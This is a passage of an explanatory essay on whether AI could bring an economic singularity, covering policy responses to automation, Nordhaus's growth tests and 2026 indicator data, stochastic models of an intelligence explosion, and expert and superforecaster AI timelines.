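| Transfers | Make up for lost wages | Can replace wages |
| Slower automation | Gives people time to adapt | Delays the loss of wages |

Retraining has the same weakness as enhancement, but it is cheaper, safer and available now. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those who qualified for a programme of retraining and income support earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers who didn't. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end, so even successful retraining may need repeating. Korinek and Stiglitz add that markets often handle large shifts between industries badly. In their account, American farm workers moved successfully into factories only when the government intervened during the Second World War.

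Wider ownership of capital would let people benefit from automation directly. Alaska already shares investment income on a small scale, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Replacing a $50,000 wage would take $1 million of capital per person at a 5% return, or about $330,000 at 15%. Wider ownership would therefore be easier to achieve if machines were very profitable, but people would need to own shares before losing their wages, because they couldn't save enough afterwards.

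Transfers don't require people to own anything in advance. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60, and automation cuts wages to 20. If output stays at 100, owners receive 80, and the government must take half of that to make up the workers' loss. If output rises to 1,000, owners receive 980, and a tax of about 4% is enough. Compensating workers therefore requires the lowest tax rate when growth is explosive and needs little human labour, which is also when enhancement seems most urgent. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend taxing things in fixed supply, such as land, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land. They also argue that compensation can be efficient, since workers would have bought insurance against automation if anyone had offered it early enough.

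Money might not replace everything that people get from work. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest subsidising jobs instead of paying a basic income if work gives people meaning. Chace is less worried. He cites a Gallup survey in which only 20% of workers felt engaged in their jobs, and notes that many retired people live happily without work. He also objects to a universal basic income because it gives everyone the same amount despite their different needs, and because a rich automated economy could afford much more. The harder problem is political, because people who depend on transfers need the owners of the machines to keep paying but can no longer threaten to strike.

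Slower automation would keep more of today's jobs for longer, and in Korinek and Suh's model a slower pace can prevent wages from collapsing. Wood objects that people would pay more for worse services, including healthcare, and that countries would have to act together or lose business to those that didn't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin warns that an organisation strong enough to stop AI development worldwide would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to seize power. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Wood quotes, proposes a milder step: removing incentives that favour replacing workers over helping them, without slowing technology as a whole. This could be worthwhile even if AI progress is slow, but it protects people only while they still add something to what the machines do alone.

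Employment figures may give little warning before machines replace most workers. Chace expects nearly everyone to keep finding work as long as some jobs need people, and then to lose it quickly once machines can do those jobs too. A government could raise taxes and send out payments within months, as many did during the pandemic, but testing a new brain implant and operating on millions of workers would take many years.

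## How well can such a transition be forecast?

Vernor Vinge thought forecasting would stop working at the singularity, however good the forecasters were. He described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable much sooner.

Robin Hanson thought this was far too pessimistic. In a February 1998 mailing list message, quoted in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?* (Sandberg, 1998), he said that none of the questions under discussion lay beyond "ordinary economics". Vinge had compared the gap between people and their successors to the gap between a goldfish and a person. Hanson answered that goldfish don't understand people because they can't handle abstract ideas at all, whereas people can and already study many kinds of minds unlike their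 own.

By September, Vinge and Hanson were closer to agreement. Vinge restated his position, saying that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson found little to object to in this wording and said the central issue was now timing. The claim that the future would be less understandable is also easier to defend than the claim that it would be unknowable. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another, yet Vinge himself had looked for a safer route.

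The date of the transition, its speed, and life afterwards may each be unpredictable, for different reasons. Vinge forecast the date (between 2005 and 2030) and the speed (faster than any earlier technical revolution), and considered only life afterwards unpredictable. Hanson describes life afterwards in detail but is much less sure of the date. The growth models deal mostly with speed, and they assume that machines can do the work. Someone could be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

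How far ahead people can see may also depend on whether they have merged with machines. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity more as a horizon that recedes as they approach. Merged people might therefore understand developments that baffle everyone else. But they couldn't know in advance when a chance discovery would come, and their future insight doesn't help anyone forecasting today.

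### Nordhaus's two routes to faster growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asks what ordinary economic data would look like if a singularity were approaching. He examines two ways growth could speed up, through what people buy or through how firms produce it.

On the demand side, suppose people buy only information and handicrafts, and information gets cheaper every year. People will buy more information, but whether they spend a larger share of their money on it depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two goods. If the elasticity is above 1, the share rises, and total consumption eventually grows as fast as productivity in the information sector. That growth could be very fast, but its rate levels off, so demand alone can't cause a singularity. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts towards handicrafts and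 growth slows.

Nordhaus checked this against 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, so demand slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information and communication categories together gained share, but the pattern wasn't consistent within the group.

On the supply side, Nordhaus uses the standard growth equations with one change, which is that all technical progress goes into capital:

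Y = F(AK, L)

As before, Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The productivity of capital, A, rises at a constant rate h. If the elasticity between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and output becomes proportional to AK. If people invest a share s of output and nothing wears out, output then grows at the rate

h + s·(Y/K)

Output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at rate h, so the second term keeps rising. For example, with h at 10%, s at 25% and Y/K starting at a third, growth starts at about 18% a year and passes 30% within nine years. Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean growth of more than 20% a year. Growth in this model is double exponential, so it does not produce a finite-time singularity.

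His simulation starts before capital dominates, with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80, although workers receive a vanishing share of income.

### The tests and their results

Nordhaus derived several signs of a supply-side singularity from this model and looked for them in US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows some of them every month. The last column of the table gives their status on 1 July 2026.

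| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, since the elasticity is close to 1 | Unclear, since timely estimates are hard to produce |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped as ambiguous |
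| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | No regular estimate |

The economy therefore passes the same two tests as it did a decade ago. Nordhaus estimated how long the two positive trends would take to matter. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital earns about 80% of income. Capital's share of US income had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to reach a comparable share of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", and kept that conclusion in the journal version (Nordhaus 2021).

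Nordhaus didn't turn his tests into a probability. In an EA Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant guessed that Nordhaus would put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at no more than 10%. Another question in the thread was how much his results should count against Roodman's projection of infinite output around 2047. The results are evidence against the idea that the acceleration had already begun by 2015. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after a new technology changed how easily capital replaces labour, and Nordhaus notes that there is no reason for this elasticity to stay constant.

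The Stanford lab dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because automation could raise or lower that ratio. Firms might build many machines before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio. But once machines do the work and keep improving, each one produces more, and the ratio falls. It also falls in Nordhaus's own limiting equation, unless one counts an improved machine as more capital.

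### Twelve indicators in 2026

The lab follows twelve indicators, including the three tests that it kept and measures such as interest rates and energy use. In July, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
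| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry; total energy use |

The lab grades each indicator by fitting a trend to data up to 2019 and simulating how far chance could move the indicator from its 2010 level. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve would still reach "mild" or better. Because the comparison is with 2010, an indicator can also get a high grade by continuing an old trend. Both indicators with strong grades have kept rising along their historical trends, so neither grade shows that recent AI has changed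 anything.

Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of the adoption of AI agents. Labour's share does fall when firms can replace workers easily. But capital's share was already rising in Nordhaus's data long before AI agents existed, and he notes that some of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's reading of real interest rates moved from neutral in June to mild in July. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Government borrowing can also raise rates, so a small rise is weak evidence that people expect to be much richer.

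The electronics indicator tests the theory more directly. It measures the share of electronics spending that ends up with the owners of capital, after tracing payments back through the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour, as in the Y = AK economy. The measured share is flat or falling slightly.

### Productivity, investment and AI's own research

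Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated that US productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average of 2%. Fortune (2026) reported that Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics told clients AI was making "a large contribution". His evidence was that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Automation would produce this pattern, but one sector over one quarter is a small sample. Official statisticians revised their figures upward in March 2026, but the Stanford lab still found no break in productivity growth in July.

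Spending on AI is easier to see. According to The Economist, Jason Furman of Harvard estimates that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Such spending would raise GDP for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless, so it doesn't measure what AI produces. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022. Forecasts for 2026 are about double the 2025 figure. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer how large a productivity boom the firms expect. The firms presumably believe in the boom, and they know things about their own models that outsiders don't. But investors in railways and fibre-optic cables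 also believed in a boom, and many lost their money even though the technology succeeded.

AI's research results have changed much faster than the economic indicators. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, then withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) cites these results and, as a measure of AI's role in OpenAI's own research, reports that by mid-August the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

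Running time doesn't measure how much the agents achieve, and OpenAI notes that its researchers also had more computing power and still had to steer the work. Even so, these results are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than anything in the national accounts. A theorem adds nothing to GDP, and neither does an improved algorithm until someone sells a service based on it. Nordhaus expected the decline of human labour to give plenty of warning, as it would in a model where capital's share climbs for decades. If a feedback loop in AI research comes first, his tests may not detect it until it has been running for some time.

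### If improvements arrive at random

Even someone who knew exactly how strong the feedback loop in AI research was couldn't calculate the date of the transition, because discoveries happen at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues add this randomness to Chan and colleagues' equation for an intelligence explosion.

In their model, the efficiency of AI software, A, stays constant until someone makes an improvement, which multiplies it by a fixed factor. The wait for each improvement is random, but improvements come more often as A rises, at an average rate proportional to A^0.39. The exponent is the difference between Chan and colleagues' central estimates for λ and β. If every improvement doubles efficiency and the first wait averages 4.5 months, the singularity arrives after 19 months on average, as it does without chance. The actual date can be far from this average, especially if progress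 comes in a few large steps:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Thousands of small improvements average out, but a long wait for one large discovery can delay everything that depends on it. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data and that their numbers "are not empirical forecasts of AI development".

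As the singularity approaches, the range of plausible dates narrows in months but not relative to the time left. With doublings, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average wait, and 90% of cases fall between 2.1 and 7.1 times. That 90% range is about 10 to 32 months when the wait averages 4.5 months, and two to seven months when it averages one month. In both cases, the latest plausible date is more than three times as far away as the earliest.

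If a safety measure takes a year to put in place and should be ready in time with 95% probability, work on it has to start while the average wait is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a wait of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to start.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell that progress was accelerating. They make the task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows how fast improvements came at the start, and has to choose between steady progress and one particular rate of acceleration. Being right 95% of the time takes this long:

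| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time needed | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

With doublings, the observer becomes confident only when progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Slower acceleration is even harder to detect. If each improvement speeds up the next by half as much, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, and not knowing the initial pace would probably raise the number by a similar factor. Real observers see product launches and papers instead of individual improvements, but they can also look inside AI companies, ask researchers what has changed and measure how much of the work AI does. The model leaves out this evidence, so the table shows the limits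 of watching only the pace of progress.

Uncertainty about the strength of the loop further widens the range of possible dates. Li and colleagues turn one of the published ranges for λ/β, 0.7 to 2.1, into a probability distribution. Under this distribution, the ratio has about a one-in-four chance of being too low for an explosion. If it is high enough, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain in these cases, because a loop that is barely strong enough can take almost any length of time to produce one.

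A fixed delay before new software reaches the machine researchers prevents the singularity in this model, as Ord found for delays between generations of AI. Growth would still be faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, the number of doublings so far would eventually double about every 6.4 months, so a 16-fold gain would become 256-fold and then 65,536-fold. This result assumes that the delay applies to every improvement, and may not hold if some improvements help the researchers immediately.

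People's decisions also affect the date. If developers always assigned half their machine researchers to other work, such as safety, the singularity in the smooth version of the model would take 2.6 times as long to arrive. To prevent it, they would have to keep raising that share, to 47% once AI was ten times as efficient as today and 85% once it was a thousand times as efficient. Forecasting the date therefore depends partly on predicting what companies and governments will do, and the forecast itself may change their decisions.

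### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They have stayed accurate over several years. But they have shown this accuracy mainly on questions about near-term geopolitical events, so we don't know how well they can forecast a technological transition decades away.

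The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports surveys from April and May 2026 that asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Superforecasters put the chance that it will happen this century at 80%. Both dates are much later than the Metaculus forecast of 2033 for "strong AGI" that FAI cited. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because an AI that passes a list of tests may still be worse than a good lawyer or manager at some parts of the job.

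The panel also forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI can complete 80% of the time:

| Group | Length by the end of 2026 | Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

At the time of the survey, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The experts expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by December 2026 and eight hours in 2030. The first forecast implies more than a doubling in about eight months, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours during 2027. The experts therefore either expected a sharp slowdown or hadn't compared their two answers. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is a lower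 standard than succeeding 80% of the time, but the experts' date of 2030 already looks late.

Forecasts of economic growth have been much more conservative, as in the expert survey that Davidson cited in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) has since asked 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects. It stopped collecting answers at the end of February, before US productivity was revised upward and before most of the year's mathematical results, so even this survey may not reflect what its participants think now.

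Asking people only for a date hides why they disagree. Two people may agree that AI will automate research by 2030 but disagree about whether this would transform the economy. In a small pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, instead asked what would follow if AI reached certain levels of research ability. Conditional forecasts like these show which part of the argument people dispute, and others can check them once the condition is met.

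### How earlier forecasts have fared

The post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks the dates by which well-known forecasters have publicly predicted artificial general intelligence. They generally moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, and further away in 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. Good forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, and nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because a forecaster who could would make it immediately. But forecasters who move together are probably reacting to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

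*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved the date slightly closer and became somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved. Its earlier model relied on one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is a better reason for confidence than a closer fit to one kind.

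Older forecasts show that someone can easily be right about technology and wrong about the economy, or the reverse. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, wrote that computers would be able to do anything a person could do "in our time". He also expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. Computers were still far from matching people when he died in 2001, but his productivity forecast held for at least half a century. Nordhaus points out that the two predictions conflict, since machines able to do all human work would probably make productivity accelerate a great deal.

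In his paper, Nordhaus expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2017. The growth rate he quotes, 82% a year, gives 2020, and the US machine Frontier reached that speed in 2022. The forecast missed by five years even though it covered a short period and computing power is one of the smoothest trends available. The error can be much larger when a forecast covers decades and the process itself changes, as with von Foerster's doomsday, which was due on 13 November 2026.

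### Why a good fit is not enough

Even a model that fits past data perfectly may fail once the economy is unlike anything in those data. Nordhaus couldn't tell whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was above or below 1. Suppose two economies start with the same output and with capital earning 40% of income, roughly as in the United States. The elasticity is 0.8 in one and 1.25 in the other. The table shows how much output rises as capital per worker increases, counting improvements in quality.

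| Capital per worker | Output, elasticity 0.8 | Output, elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.30 | × 1.33 |
| × 1,000 | × 4.9 | × 51 |
| × 1,000,000 | × 7.1 | × 16,000 |

After capital doubles, output in the two economies differs by only 3%, a gap that decades of wars, recessions and revised statistics could easily hide. Capital's share of income separates them better, at 36% in the first and 43% in the second, which is why Nordhaus includes it among his tests. But changes in house prices, market power or taxes can also move the share by several points. Both models might therefore fit the available data equally well, although one predicts that output can never rise more than eightfold and the other predicts Nordhaus's singularity. The elasticity could also change during the transition if engineers first automate the tasks that machines do best.

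Some economists also favour steady growth for reasons that don't depend on data. They accept an equation for knowledge only if it makes sense at every date, past and future. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is knowledge, an r above 1 makes knowledge infinite at a finite future date, and an r below 1 makes it start from nothing at some past date. Only r = 1, which gives steady exponential growth, avoids both problems. Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold forever, and Ord defends hyperbolic models on the same ground.

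Evidence from near-full automation would improve forecasts more than another decade of the usual national statistics. An industry whose whole supply chain ran almost without workers would show whether output keeps rising in proportion to the machines or whether some remaining human task holds it back. No such industry exists yet, and the highest share of spending that goes to capital in any US industry is lower than it was earlier this century.
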